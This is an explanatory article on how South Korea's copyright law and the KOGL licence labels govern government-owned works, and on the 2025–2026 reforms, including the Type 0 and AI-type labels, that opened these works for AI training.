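# South Korea's opening of government-owned works for AI training

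## Public works and the Korean open licence, 2012 to 2024

On 28 January 2026 the South Korean government decided to add two labels to the Korea Open Government License (KOGL), whose labels show the conditions for using a public work. Type 0 allows any use with no conditions, not even naming the source. The AI type is added to an older label and lifts that label's restrictions only for AI training. The core of the reform was removing the legal uncertainty that companies and researchers had complained about, according to Asia Business Daily's *New "AI Type" Introduced for Public Works... Lowering Barriers for AI Training*.

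A public work is a copyrightable work, such as a report, photograph or recording, whose economic rights belong wholly or partly to the state, a local government or a public institution. Training a model on such works involves copyright because the developer copies them while collecting them, storing them and processing them into a form that the training software can read. The Korea Culture Information Service Agency, which runs KOGL, illustrates these steps with food photographs in its report on demand for public works, *공공저작물 이용활성화를 위한 수요 분석 연구*. The raw data are the photographs as an agency holds them. Preparing them involves discarding the blurred and low-quality ones, then labelling each remaining picture with the dish it shows (bibimbap, say) and the dish's position in the frame. In the process, the developer makes several copies of each photograph and may crop or convert some of them.

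Korean law divides copyright into economic rights, which the owner can sell together or separately, and moral rights, which the author cannot sell. The handbook to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism's guideline on public works, *공공저작물 저작권 관리 및 이용 지침* (2019), lists seven economic rights: copying, public performance, public transmission, exhibition, distribution, rental, and the making of derivative works such as translations and adaptations. The moral rights are the right to decide on publication, the right to be named as author, and the right to integrity, which protects the work's content, form and title against alteration. In a training project, storing a report on a server is copying, giving the dataset to another company is distribution or transmission, and translating the text produces a derivative work.

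Article 7 of the Copyright Act excludes some government writing from copyright: laws, treaties and ordinances, official notices and directives, court judgments, and the state's own compilations and translations of these. Copyright can still restrict the use of everything else that public bodies produce, such as research reports, guidebooks, photographs, films, maps and teaching materials. When staff write a work on duty and the body publishes it under its own name, the body counts as the author, and the economic rights last 70 years from publication.

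### The free-use rule of 2014

Before 2014, anyone who wanted to reuse a protected government publication had to ask the agency and any other rights holder. Article 24-2 of the Copyright Act, in force since 1 July 2014, removed that step for many works. The reasoning was that taxpayers had already paid for them. The rule covers a work that the state or a local government has produced in the course of its duties and made public, and also a work for which it holds all the economic rights by contract. Anyone may use either without permission, unless one of four exceptions applies. In the English wording of the Korea Copyright Commission's *Copyright law*, they concern a work that:

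- includes information pertaining to national security;
- corresponds to an individual's privacy or to confidential business information;
- includes information whose disclosure other Acts limit;
- stands in the Korea Copyright Commission's register and is managed as state-owned or public property.

The Culture ministry asks agencies to read all of these exceptions narrowly. A defence ministry press release is not a security matter just because of its subject, since the ministry wrote it for the public. "Confidential business information" means the same as a trade secret in unfair-competition law. For the limits in "other Acts", the handbook cites the freedom-of-information statute, which lists eight categories of information that an agency may withhold, from criminal investigations to facts that could encourage property speculation.

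The fourth exception covers works that the agency has registered and manages as property. Unlike the first three exceptions, it doesn't depend on what the work contains, so even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the work itself that it applies. Under paragraph 3 of the article, the head of the agency can still release such a work and then mark it with a KOGL label.

Where no exception applies, Article 24-2 does not limit use to non-commercial purposes, and Article 36 also allows users to translate or adapt the work. A work needs no label to qualify. Read literally, these provisions would have allowed a developer to copy a ministry's own reports for training from July 2014 onwards.

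It is hard to tell which reports qualify, because outside contractors write much of what ministries publish, and a ministry may not hold all the economic rights to a report that carries its name. The standard terms for government service contracts make the agency and the contractor joint owners, in equal shares, unless they agree otherwise. Even an agency that buys out the contractor may be unable to let anyone adapt the report. Under Article 45, a transfer of "all economic rights" presumably leaves out the right to make derivative works, except for computer programs, unless the contract expressly names that right. People in photographs also have rights in their own likeness, which no copyright contract covers.

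Article 24-2 only limits the economic rights in these works, which remain under copyright. Moral rights and the duty to name the source also remain. Seo and Joung (2022), in *공공저작물로서 정부간행물 자유이용 촉진을 위한 저작권정보 관리에 관한 연구*, a study of copyright records in central government, write that Korean scholars had argued for treating such works as unprotected, as they say the United States and Germany do.

That duty comes from Article 37. As worded in 2019, it requires anyone who uses a work under the part of the Act that limits economic rights to state the source, except for uses under Articles 26, 29 to 32, 34 and 35-2. The duty applies to uses under Article 24-2, which is in that part of the Act and not among the exemptions. The Culture ministry reads the law the same way, since Article 20 of its guideline obliges users of public works to name the source under both Article 37 and the licence. The Korea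 Legislation Research Institute's *COPYRIGHT ACT*, an English version of the statute, gives the exempt Article 35-2 the heading "Temporary Reproduction in Course of Using Works". This shows that the legislature could exempt a technical kind of copying from the duty, but it did not exempt the use of public works.

Users have some flexibility in how they credit a work. Article 37 requires them to name the source in a manner that is reasonable in the circumstances, and to give the author's name if the work bears one. Article 12, on the moral right to be named, also allows the name to be omitted where the nature of the work or the purpose and form of its use makes this unavoidable. Neither provision was written for training sets of millions of documents.

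### Public institutions

The free-use rule names only the state and local governments. Korea also has many "public institutions" in a narrower legal sense. These are corporations and other bodies, legally separate from the government, that the finance ministry designates under the Act on the Management of Public Institutions. They include state-run companies and bodies that manage public funds or carry out tasks on a ministry's behalf. A body can qualify if, for instance, the government supplies more than half its revenue or holds at least half its shares. The public disclosure system listed 316 public institutions in 2015. The two public broadcasters, KBS and EBS, cannot be designated.

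Under a separate paragraph of Article 24-2, the state *may* set up policies to promote the use of these institutions' works, with the details left to a presidential decree. The paragraph does not free the works themselves. The legislature might have held back for some of the reasons the handbook accepts for keeping an institution's work closed. One is that sales of the work make up a large part of the institution's income. Some institutions depend partly on such sales, while ministries rarely do. Other accepted reasons are that publishing exam questions would ruin a question bank and that a leak abroad would do harm.

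The publisher's legal status therefore matters a great deal to users. If a ministry publishes a report written by its own staff without a label, the statute still allows free use unless an exception applies. If a state-run company publishes a similar report without one, the user has no statutory permission and has to ask. If the company adds a label, the report can be used under a licence, and the duty to name the source comes more from the licence terms and the author's moral right than from Article 37. The Korea Culture Information Service Agency concedes that the boundaries of the category remain vague after ten years, and adds that they do not matter to users, who want content their taxes paid for without copyright trouble.

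### The labels

KOGL is slightly older than the free-use rule. Its website opened in 2012, and the Culture ministry runs it through the Korea Culture Information Service Agency. A ministry notice of January 2016 sets out the four labels below. All four require the user to name the source, and none requires a fee. The English names follow the National Institute of Korean Language's *Korea Open Government License(KOGL) information*.

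| Label | English name | Commercial use | Modification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | Source Indication | Allowed | Allowed |
| Type 2 | Source Indication + Commercial Use Prohibition | Barred | Allowed |
| Type 3 | Source Indication + Change Prohibition | Allowed | Barred |
| Type 4 | Source Indication + Commercial Use Prohibition + Change Prohibition | Barred | Barred |

The agency's later report also shows a mark for works whose copyright has expired, with no conditions attached.

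The full licence terms are more demanding than the labels in the table. To credit the source, a user must name the institution, the author as shown on the work, and the year of publication, and add a link where the medium permits. If the work is available free on the institution's website, the user must say so in a way others can easily notice. The user must not imply that the institution sponsors the new product. The institution does not guarantee the work's accuracy or continued supply, and accepts no liability for losses. A breach of any condition ends the permission automatically, and the user must stop using the work at once.

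Two further rules matter for anyone who builds datasets. First, a user may not pass the licence on. The Culture ministry explains in the handbook's question-and-answer section that a person who takes a labelled work cannot offer it to others under the same label. Those recipients have to get their own permission from the original source. Second, an institution may have to replace a label, for example because a co-owner has changed the scope of its consent. The 2016 notice protects people who relied on the old label from being held responsible and lets them keep using the work, as long as no infringement of a third party's rights is at issue. The protection therefore does not cover a label that was wrong from the start because an outside author never agreed to it. A dispute over a mislabelled work has since reached a court.

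The institution that manages the work chooses the label, though the rules limit its choice, at least on paper. Type 1 is the default when the institution holds all the economic rights and no exception applies. The handbook allows Types 2 to 4 when the public interest is sensitive to changes in the work or to commercial use, or when free release would seriously affect the institution's survival. The institution is then supposed to register the work with the Korea Copyright Commission before attaching the stricter label. If an outsider owns part of the rights, the label depends on what the outsider has consented to.

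The Culture ministry also sees a legal objection to Type 2 and Type 4, the two labels that bar commercial use. The Act on public data forbids public bodies to prohibit or restrict commercial use of their data, apart from stated exceptions, and a digital report can be both "public data" and a public work. The two labels are therefore hard to reconcile with the Act when the institution owns the whole work and has no special ground for refusal. Officials seem to have been unconvinced. In the handbook, one questioner calls releasing a work under Type 1 "very burdensome" for the official in charge. The ministry answers that labels barring commercial use miss the purpose of the system, but that opening a work under one is still worthwhile.

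### What the 2019 guideline asks of institutions

The guideline took effect on 31 January 2019 and applies to the state, local governments and designated public institutions alike. Most of it concerns work that has to happen long before a user sees a label. Each institution must:

- appoint a responsible officer and a working-level official for public works, and publish their names on its website;
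- state in every commissioning contract who will own the copyright, and try to acquire all economic rights, the right to make derivative works included, where free public use is desirable;
- check who owns what in its existing works and keep the results in a database, sorted by year of acquisition, until the copyright expires;
- label the works that people may freely use, and supply them free of charge or at bare cost;
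- sign no contract that gives a third party exclusive rights over a work meant for free use.

An institution may stop supplying a work if users break the terms or a dispute arises, but it must announce this on its website and inform the minister. The ministry can inspect how well institutions manage this and recommend improvements.

The handbook shows that ordinary practice was very different. One official describes buying texts and photographs for less than a million won with only spoken consent. The ministry replies that the institution has probably bought a copy to put on its website and that the copyright stays with the creator. When another official asks about old material, the ministry answers that public bodies usually keep documents for five years, so most of the older contracts have been shredded and it may be hard to find out anything about the copyright. By then, copyright was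 already blocking the release of government data. Of 1,090 refusals to provide public data up to 30 November 2015, 701, or about 64%, concerned copyrighted works.

### How many works carry a label

Digital Today put the number of labelled works at 33.4 million when it reported the January 2026 decision. The government had cleared about 11 million of these, roughly a third, for a group of Korean AI developers in September 2025. All of the cleared works were Type 1 or Type 3, but Digital Today gave no figures for individual types, so the 11 million may not include every work in those two groups. If it does, about two thirds of all labelled works either barred commercial use or carried the expired-copyright mark. Types 2 and 4 would then be far more common than expected under a policy with Type 1 as its default.

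The headline number is also a poor guide to what a person could download from the KOGL site. The Korea Culture Information Service Agency reports that users downloaded 83,600 works, excluding fonts, at least once between 2018 and 2023, or about 57.4% of the works in the site's database of original files. That implies a database of about 146,000 files. Most of the millions counted in the headline number are presumably posts on institutions' own websites, which the KOGL site collects and links to automatically once an institution registers the page.

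People came to the site mainly for fonts and photographs rather than documents. Font downloads peaked at about 270,000 in 2022, and 57% of the search terms that led people to the site were about fonts. The agency connects this interest in fonts with lawsuits over commercial ones. Only 22 other works passed 1,000 downloads, mostly travel photographs. Education accounted for 42.9% of uses, and apps, websites and other IT work for 28.9%. The same report proposes building AI training data from public works, and argues that they could be an important alternative for developers who worry about infringement. But the proposal is about photographs and video, and does not address whether the conditions of Types 1 to 4 would permit training.

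### The officials who apply the labels

The best evidence on how agencies came to attach labels, or not, is the interview study by Seo and Joung. They approached the 20 agencies with the most titles in the National Archives' collection of government publications for 2014 to 2020, assuming that heavy publishers would care most about the subject. Nine agencies took part. Ten records managers and publications staff answered written questions by email between 4 April and 11 May 2022. Seven officials who had produced publications, from three of the same agencies, did so between 2 and 13 June. The researchers telephoned when an answer was unclear.

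In every agency, the official in charge of the publication decided whether it was a public work and which label it should carry. Officials usually decided this once the manuscript was finished and the agency was about to apply to the National Archives for a registration number. Of the seven officials, three found the judgement difficult, two did not really know how to make it, and one found it easy. They mentioned old photographs whose owners nobody could trace, and reports containing other people's material without a clear source. Some copied what their predecessors had done. One interviewee on the records side attributed the difficulty to a lack of knowledge of copyright and the variety of material within a single publication.

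Agencies often kept no record of the decision. Only three of the nine recorded copyright information systematically, two in an internal system and one in an Excel file. None used the government's records management system for it. The National Archives' metadata standard makes it compulsory to record whether a publication is a public work and which KOGL label it has, but the records system had no field for either. The application form for a registration number also had no place for the label. It included a question about whether the Archives could put the full text online, but putting a text online lets people read it without telling them whether they may copy it. The Archives' website therefore showed no labels, and agencies sometimes displayed one label on a web page and another inside the document.

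The study's most worrying finding for users is that many agencies left the copyright in commissioned reports in joint ownership under the standard contract terms, then labelled the reports Type 4 and put them on their websites. An agency may use a jointly owned report for its own work, but it needs the contractor's consent to license the report to the public. If it did not get that consent, people who follow the label can still infringe the contractor's copyright. This practice may also explain some of the surplus of restrictive labels, although the study did not count how many.

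Seo and Joung propose amending the law to make Type 1 compulsory for every work that the state or a local government must leave free under Article 24-2, with the four exceptions kept. The guideline already tells agencies to label their works, but the Act does not, and one interviewee complained of having no way to force colleagues to supply copyright information or apply a label. A compulsory label would show users which publications are free. Seo and Joung expect it would also push officials to buy the full economic rights from contractors instead of settling for joint ownership. They also propose adding a copyright field to the records system, including label information in every application for a registration number, and naming a group of colleagues to help the official decide.

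The second half of the proposal seems at least as important as the first. An official who cannot tell whether the agency owns a photograph will still not know once the law requires a label, and a wrong Type 1 label does more harm than a missing one because people act on it. Some interviewees also resisted the extra recording. Two thought that entering the label when applying for a number would duplicate work. One of them thought so because the Archives already asked for consent to show the text, which suggests that even specialists did not clearly distinguish permission to read from free use.

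The sample of 17 people is small, and 11 of the 20 agencies did not take part. The study covers only central government publications and leaves out photographs and films. It includes no interviews with anyone at the public institutions, where no statutory permission applies to works that lack a label.

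## Why AI developers could not rely on the old licence, and the steps of 2025

Even when a work carried the correct KOGL label, AI developers could not be sure that they were allowed to train on it. Companies told the government that the licence conditions, including the duty to cite the source of each work, caused this uncertainty, Digital Today reported. The conditions suit someone who puts one photograph in a brochure or quotes one report on a website. A training run uses millions of documents at once, and each condition causes a different difficulty at that scale.

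### Naming the source

All four labels carry this condition. If a developer collected 12 million works and an employee needed one minute per work to find the details for a full credit, the task would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. A program could do it far faster where websites present the details in a fixed form. But most of the agencies that Seo and Joung studied kept no systematic copyright records, and a program cannot retrieve an author's name if nobody recorded it.

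If the developer managed to compile the list, it would fill 240,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Putting it on a website would arguably be enough, since Article 37 requires only credit in a manner reasonable in the circumstances. This would be risky, though, because inadequate credit would end the permission to use the work. Removing one document from a trained model is much harder than deleting a photograph from a website, and the only sure way is to retrain the model without it.

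Another problem is that when a model answers a question about, say, housing subsidies, the developer usually cannot name a single report as the source, because training combines the effects of many documents. A model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts a little at a time. Suppose one of these numbers is 2.00, and three documents would separately change it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.01. The training software applies the average, +0.01, and the number becomes 2.01. The third document alone would have produced the same result, so nobody can tell from 2.01 which documents were used. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times with far larger groups of documents.

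A model does sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, and the source is then identifiable, at least in principle. Some services also look up documents while answering and can link to them. Neither case helps identify the millions of works that had only a small effect on the model's numbers.

A missing credit would be hard to spot from the outside, but developers could not count on it going unnoticed. LG AI Research's *AI Compliance*, a set of slides on legal risks, cites Tremblay v. OpenAI, a US lawsuit by book authors, and reports that a federal court ordered OpenAI in January 2025 to disclose data it had used to train GPT-4. A Korean court might not go as far, but a developer has to plan for the possibility that someone will examine its training data.

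### The ban on commercial use

Types 2 and 4 rule out commercial use, and most organisations that can afford to train a large model are companies. The condition is at least clear for these companies, which have to leave the works out or ask each institution for permission.

The position is less clear for universities and company research teams. A university could train an experimental model on Type 2 works but might then be unable to let anyone build a product on it. Data that a company collects for research tend to end up in its products. LG AI Research explains that cleaning and tokenising (converting text into units that a model can process) take months and cost hundreds of millions of won, so most companies keep the prepared data for the next version of the model. If a developer mixes Type 2 works into that data without recording which documents they are, every later commercial version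 has a licensing problem.

### The ban on modification

Types 3 and 4 forbid users to change the work. Training software can't read a report as published, so the developer always converts it. Only some steps in the conversion count as changing the work.

The same slides show how tokenising works. The software splits the sentence "I love artificial intelligence!" into six tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks): "I", "love", "arti", "ficial", "intelligence" and "!". It then replaces them with the numbers 40, 345, 1281, 3146, 9823 and 0. Anyone with the list of tokens can turn the numbers back into the original sentence. There is therefore a good argument that tokenising only changes the format, like saving a photograph as a different type of file.

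Cleaning and cutting are harder to defend this way. A developer typically strips out menus, page numbers, repeated passages and personal details, and cuts long reports into pieces of a fixed length. Nobody could restore the original from what remains, and someone who published a report in that state would plainly have modified it. But a developer who trains on the pieces never shows them to readers, and one could argue that the ban exists to stop altered versions of official documents from circulating.

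LG AI Research states in its slides that training copies, transforms and distributes the source data, and adds in brackets that the transformation may instead amount to creating a derivative work. The second description is riskier for a developer because making derivative works is a separate economic right. The laboratory did not choose between the two descriptions, even though it could call on lawyers at one of Korea's largest corporate groups. A small company is unlikely to have felt safer using a Type 3 report.

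### What companies told the government in July 2025

These doubts became more pressing in the summer of 2025, when the government began paying for large Korean models. The Science ministry's sovereign model project funds teams of Korean companies and researchers to build general-purpose models that can compete internationally. On 23 June the ministry invited public and private bodies to supply training data to the project by 21 July. It offered them help processing their data and priority access to services, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Collecting Training Data for Domestic AI*.

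Four days after that deadline, AI and data companies met the ministry in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *Need for AI Training Without Lawsuit Risks* sums up their complaint that they did not know where public data were or whether they could use them, and that careless use carried a high risk of lawsuits. Only part of this concerned KOGL. Kim Sunghoon, the chief executive of the AI company Upstage, wanted textbooks, university entrance exams and civil service exams, but could find nobody to tell him how to buy them or at what price. He was willing to pay through a scheme similar to copyright royalties. Jung Jinwoo of Twelve Labs, a start-up that makes AI for video, wanted original broadcast footage and security camera recordings. The obstacles were privacy and the lack of a clear standard for when a recording no longer identifies anyone. He also thought the closed "data safe zones" that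 companies have to work in were unsuitable for training large models.

A better licence for public works would have helped little with either exam questions or recordings of people. Institutions may keep exam questions closed under the Culture ministry's handbook, and a copyright label cannot replace the consent of the people in a recording.

The companies agreed more on timing. They expected new legislation to take at least a year and asked for something quicker. Choi Hongseop, the chief executive of Maum AI, proposed changing decrees, which do not have to go through parliament, so that companies could start training immediately and leave the question of using the results until later. He also wanted a public insurance scheme against lawsuits over training data. Ryu Jemyoung, a vice minister at the Science ministry, answered that the government would build consensus through practical tests,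 including regulatory sandboxes, which exempt new products or services from existing rules within set limits of time, place and scale.

### Nearly 12 million works for five teams

On 4 August the ministry chose five consortia for the sovereign model project, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The consortia were to share 200 billion won (about $136 million) of support, including data and the use of graphics processors, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

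On 11 September, a sandbox review committee approved a request from the National Information Society Agency, a public body that promotes the use of digital technology, to process nearly 12 million public works for the project (MLex, *South Korea allows use of nearly 12 million public works*, 2025). These were materials such as press releases and publications issued by the government and public organisations. The processed works were to go to the five consortia.

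The Science ministry, which announced the decision, runs its sandbox under a special act on information and communications technology. The law firm Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부, ICT 규제 샌드박스 신속 처리제 도입* (2024) explains the two kinds of exemption under this act. A temporary permit lets a company put a new product on the market. A test exemption suspends some or all of the relevant rules so that someone can test a technology, for instance for safety. The September approval was presumably a test exemption, since the agency wanted to process data and had no product to sell.

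All of the works (about 11 million by Digital Today's later count) were Type 1 or Type 3, which already allow commercial use. The consortia still needed relief from the duty to name every source and, for the Type 3 works, from the ban on modification, which suggests that the government was trying to remove these two obstacles. The arrangement also conflicted with the KOGL rule against passing the licence on, since an agency that collects millions of works, processes them and gives them to five consortia is doing something very close to that.

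For the five consortia, this answered the complaints of July in less than seven weeks, and a central agency did much of the preparation. But companies outside the consortia gained nothing and still had to interpret the labels themselves. They did not benefit much from the project until August 2026, when the ministry released 29 of the teams' own data sets (Financial News, *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free*, 2026).

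Second, a sandbox may offer only limited protection against private copyright claims. The committee can suspend rules that the government enforces, and a public body can waive conditions on works it owns, but neither owns the half share that a contractor may hold in a commissioned report. The September release left out works labelled Type 4, including the jointly owned reports that Seo and Joung described. But a report wrongly labelled Type 1 could easily have been among the 12 million works.

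### The Copyright Commission's free data sets

Developers outside the consortia did have one source free of copyright worries. Since 2022 the Korea Copyright Commission has built data sets for AI training and offered them to everyone through its website Gongu Madang ("Shared Yard"). The commission's *Shared yard artificial intelligence source data* lists 12 sets, which together hold about 7.25 million items.

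| Year | Items | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 6,775,866 | Self-driving, speech from broadcasts, Korean-English dialogues, sign language videos |
| 2023 | 233,007 | Korean images with text, more broadcast speech, videos of hazardous chemicals, pictures of household goods |
| 2024 | 242,986 | Pictures of taekwondo, royal palaces, webtoons and folk paintings |
| 2025 (planned) | 299,714 | Movements from ritual dance, taekkyeon (a martial art) and K-pop choreography; traditional music |

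The contents are very different from those of the September release, although the total looks comparable. The first year accounts for 93% of the items, and the later sets are mainly pictures and recordings of movement. These would be useful for teaching a model to recognise a palace roof or a taekwondo kick, but a developer who needs long Korean documents on law, health or the economy would find little here apart from the dialogues and broadcast text. An item may be a single picture or a short exchange, so 7 million items can contain much less text than 7 million reports.

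The Commission dealt with copyright in another way by building the sets from material that was free to use from the start, so developers had no conditions to interpret. But it added fewer than 250,000 items a year in 2023 and 2024, while the September decision opened nearly 12 million existing works at once.

### The plan of 27 November 2025

Four days after the sandbox approval, President Lee Jae Myung held the first deregulation meeting of his presidency. The government promised that, before the end of the year, it would make it easier for AI developers to use copyrighted content and public data. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea promises swift easing of regulations on AI developers' data use*, reported that guidelines on fair use and changes to related laws could come as early as November.

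The details came on 27 November in a "roadmap" of 67 tasks, which 25 ministries had worked out with companies, research institutes and other experts. The Asia Business Daily's *Opening Public Data for AI Training* reports three promises that bear directly on public works:

- a new category of public works that companies may use for AI training, "this month";
- a requirement to put KOGL labels on public works, in 2026;
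- clearer protection from liability for officials who open data, with guidelines based on actual cases.

The new category would let every developer do what the sandbox had allowed five consortia to do. Compulsory labels would partly meet Seo and Joung's 2022 proposal, but the plan as reported did not require Type 1 in particular, so an official could still choose Type 4.

The third promise dealt with the officials' reluctance. Son Dongkyun, who heads the government's regulatory coordination office, said that opening data often takes more than a year and that only 2.3% of public institutions had reported opening any in the previous year. The newspaper elsewhere gives roughly the same figure as the share of public data in use, so it is unclear what was counted. The plan's explanation, that officials hold data back because they fear the legal and administrative consequences, is more convincing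 than the figure. Shin & Kim point out that amendments to the special act behind the sandbox, in force since April 2025, had already created a basis for exempting officials from liability when they take the initiative. The government planned to spell out such rules in a form that officials could apply, and would also consider rewarding those who opened data.

This protection covers the official but not the developer. If an official wrongly clears a report that a contractor partly owns, the contractor can still sue the company that trained on it. Officials with less to fear may make more of these mistakes, although they should also release many more safe works. None of the measures the newspaper lists resembles the insurance Choi had asked for in July.

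Under the plan, the government also wanted to select 100 high-value public data sets based on what companies asked for and begin releasing them that month. It promised standards to make public data easier to use for training, because much of the data already open needed further processing. From 2026, a task force under the interior ministry was to review laws that restrict the opening of data, such as the Framework Act on National Taxes and the Statistics Act. Changes to these laws could also widen the free-use rule of 2014, which does not apply to information whose disclosure other Acts limit.

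The government announced the new category in late January 2026, two months after the plan. It is unclear how late this was, because the sources disagree about the government's timetable. The Asia Business Daily reported that the category and the fair-use guidelines were both due "this month" (November), while Werner (2025), in *South Korea Unveils Sweeping AI Deregulation Roadmap*, gives December for the guidelines. If the category was also due in December, it came about one month late. The five consortia presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December (The Korea Times, 2025), while other developers were still working with the four old labels.

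## The January 2026 decision: Type 0 and the AI type

Developers outside the consortia got new terms on 28 January 2026, when the ministers concerned with science and technology adopted the "Plan to Expand the Use of Public Works for AI Training" at their fourth meeting. The joint plan by the Culture ministry and the Science ministry created two new categories of public works, Type 0 and the AI type, instead of the one promised in the November roadmap.

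Press reports disagree about the date of the meeting. One Digital Today article gives 24 January, but another gives 28 January, as does Asia Business Daily. The later date is almost certainly right, since 24 January 2026 was a Saturday.

The licence was a small item on a long agenda. The ministers also discussed the national research investment strategy for 2026 to 2030, a research programme called K-Moonshot, information security, and support for the government's own AI projects. Thirty-three ministries, agencies and commissions were to spend 2.4 trillion won on those projects, five times as much as the year before. Contractors on the projects would presumably also want Korean administrative documents as training data, so the government had its own reasons for wanting clear terms.

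### The legal form of the change

Neither label needed an act of parliament. KOGL is formally a "marking standard" under the enforcement decree of the Copyright Act, and the culture minister sets its labels and their conditions by notice. The ministry added Type 0 and the AI type to this standard, according to a Digital Today article on the government's later copyright guide. Asia Business Daily's *Commercial Crawling Also Allowed If Criteria Are Met* dates both their introduction and the start of their use to 28 January, so there seems to have been no waiting period.

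The ministry could bring the labels into use without rewriting its 2019 guideline. The guideline defines KOGL as the standard the minister has set and announced, and it tells public bodies to apply KOGL to their published works. New labels in the standard therefore become available to every body the guideline covers.

This was about as quick a route as Korean law offers, and the companies had asked for speed in July. But a notice ranks below an act, so it can't repeal anything in the Copyright Act. Anyone who relies on the free-use rule of 2014 must still name the source under Article 37. Type 0 can drop this duty only because it is a permission from the owner. Someone with the owner's permission doesn't need the free-use rule, and an owner may give permission without requiring credit. The author has a separate moral right to be named, but a ministry that counts as the author of its own report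 can presumably agree to go unnamed.

If that reading is correct, a Type 0 label gives users more freedom than the Act. A ministry's unlabelled press release is already free to use under Article 24-2, provided the user names the ministry. With a Type 0 label, the user would not have to name it. However, Article 20 of the guideline, in its 2019 wording, requires every user to name the source. Unless the ministry has changed that article, it is hard to reconcile with a label that has no conditions.

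### Type 0

Type 0 allows any use, including commercial use and modification, without requiring users to name the source. It is not limited to AI, so a publisher may print and sell a Type 0 report, a teacher may shorten it for a class, and a developer may train a model on it.

Type 0 may also help projects outside AI, such as OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers maintain. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Korea Open Government License*, volunteers may not import Type 1 data without explicit permission from the institution. One reason is that it is impossible to credit thousands of data sources on every map made from the database. Another is that OpenStreetMap has to pass on all its data under its own licence, which the Type 1 terms do not expressly allow. The wiki treats Type 0 as compatible in principle, though importers still have to check for third-party rights.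 The page carries a warning that editors dispute its accuracy, so it is weak evidence on the law. It does show that anyone who merges thousands of sources into one product, not just an AI developer, has difficulty crediting them all, and that Type 0 removes this difficulty.

The name can mislead people who work with older data. The same wiki lists works with expired copyright as the "former Type 0". If that is right, a catalogue compiled before 2026 may use "Type 0" for those works, whereas the new Type 0 covers works still under copyright whose owner has waived the licence conditions. Expired works are free to use whatever the institution does, but free use of a new Type 0 work depends on the institution's right to release it.

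Even use with "no conditions" is limited by moral rights, which do not come from the licence. The Culture ministry's handbook gives examples of changes that could infringe these rights even where a label allows modification, such as altering the findings or statistics in a research report so that readers are misled, or cropping a photograph so that it conveys something markedly different from what the photographer intended. The handbook dates from 2019 and discusses the old labels, but its reasoning rests on the Copyright Act, which the January decision did not change. These examples would rarely matter to a developer who only trains a model on a report, and are more relevant to someone who republishes an altered one.

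### The AI type

An institution uses the AI type only as an addition to one of the four older labels. The work is then free to use for AI training, and the older label still applies to every other use.

According to press descriptions, works under the AI type may be used "freely" for training, even where the older label bars commercial use or modification. The descriptions are less explicit about whether developers must name the source. The sensible reading is that they need not, because the government offers the AI type for all four older labels, including Type 1, whose main condition is naming the source. If that condition still applied, adding the AI type to a Type 1 work would be pointless.

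Permission to train must also cover the copying and conversion that training requires. It is less clear whether a company may sell a data set it has prepared from, for example, Type 4 works that also carry the AI type. The buyer would use the data only for training, but the sale may count as an ordinary commercial use, which Type 4 bars.

The table below covers all nine possibilities. The three middle columns apply to every use other than AI training, and the last applies to training a model for sale.

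| Label on the work | Name the source? | Commercial use | Modification | Training a commercial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 0 | No | Allowed | Allowed | Free |
| Type 1 | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if the developer names the source |
| Type 1 + AI type | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Free |
| Type 2 | Yes | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Type 2 + AI type | Yes | Barred | Allowed | Free |
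| Type 3 | Yes | Allowed | Barred | Uncertain, and the developer must name the source |
| Type 3 + AI type | Yes | Allowed | Barred | Free |
| Type 4 | Yes | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Type 4 + AI type | Yes | Barred | Barred | Free |

It is unclear whether Type 3 allows AI training, because preparing a document for training may count as modifying it. The Cultural Heritage Administration's *Types and Mark Design for KOGL* describes the Type 3 condition as a ban on changing or modifying "the contents of public work", and the Korean terms also refer to the contents. This wording helps developers who argue that tokenising changes only a work's format. Developers don't need this argument for works released under the AI type.

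The last column is the same for five of the nine labels, Type 0 and the four AI-type combinations. A developer who only wants to train a model can therefore sort a collection by checking whether each label is Type 0 or includes the AI type. This is much easier to automate than tracking three conditions for each work. The developer should still store the full label with each file, because someone at the company may later want to use a training photograph in an advertisement.

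The AI type should suit a cautious institution better than Type 0. Institutions choose stricter labels than Type 1 partly because of worries that have little to do with training. If an official fears that a company will print a palace photograph on souvenirs, or that someone will circulate a doctored safety manual, the official can keep the Type 4 label and still let developers train on the work.

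Other worries still apply to AI training. A model trained on the safety manual may garble its advice, which is close to what the ban on modification was meant to prevent. If an institution earns part of its income from selling textbooks, a model trained on them may answer the questions people used to buy the books for. Such an institution has good reason to withhold the AI type, and nothing in the January plan prevents it.

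### One company and four documents

Suppose a Korean company is training a text-and-image model to sell. It wants to use a ministry's report on housing subsidies (labelled Type 1), a state-run tourism body's photograph of a fortress (Type 4) and a ministry's press release (Type 0). It wants to know what would change if the tourism body added the AI type to the photograph. Assume each body owns all the rights in its work, no recognisable person appears in the photograph, and the company relies on the licences rather than on fair use (Article 35-5 of the Copyright Act, which allows some uses without permission, depending on four factors).

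Before the decision, the company could copy the Type 1 report, clean it and train on it, as long as it named the source. The handbook says to put the credit on the cover or inside a book, in the closing credits or subtitles of a film, in the file name of a sound recording, or on a product or its packaging, but it has no entry for an AI model. Where the usual credit would make a work hard to use, the user can change its place and manner with the author's consent. The company could therefore write to the ministry and ask it to accept one line in a long list on the company's website, though doing this for a million reports would hardly be feasible.

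The decision did not change the Type 1 conditions, so the company must still give credit unless the ministry adds the AI type or replaces the Type 1 label with Type 0.

The company may not train its commercial model on the Type 4 photograph that lacks the AI type, either before or after the decision, unless the tourism body gives individual permission. The Korea Culture Information Service Agency licenses works on behalf of institutions through a system called ALRIGHT, sometimes for a fee. If the tourism body has placed the photograph there, the company can apply, pay any fee and download it. But according to the handbook, ALRIGHT grants permission only for an approved period. A time limit is workable for a poster campaign but awkward for a model, because the effects of training on the photograph remain after the period ends.

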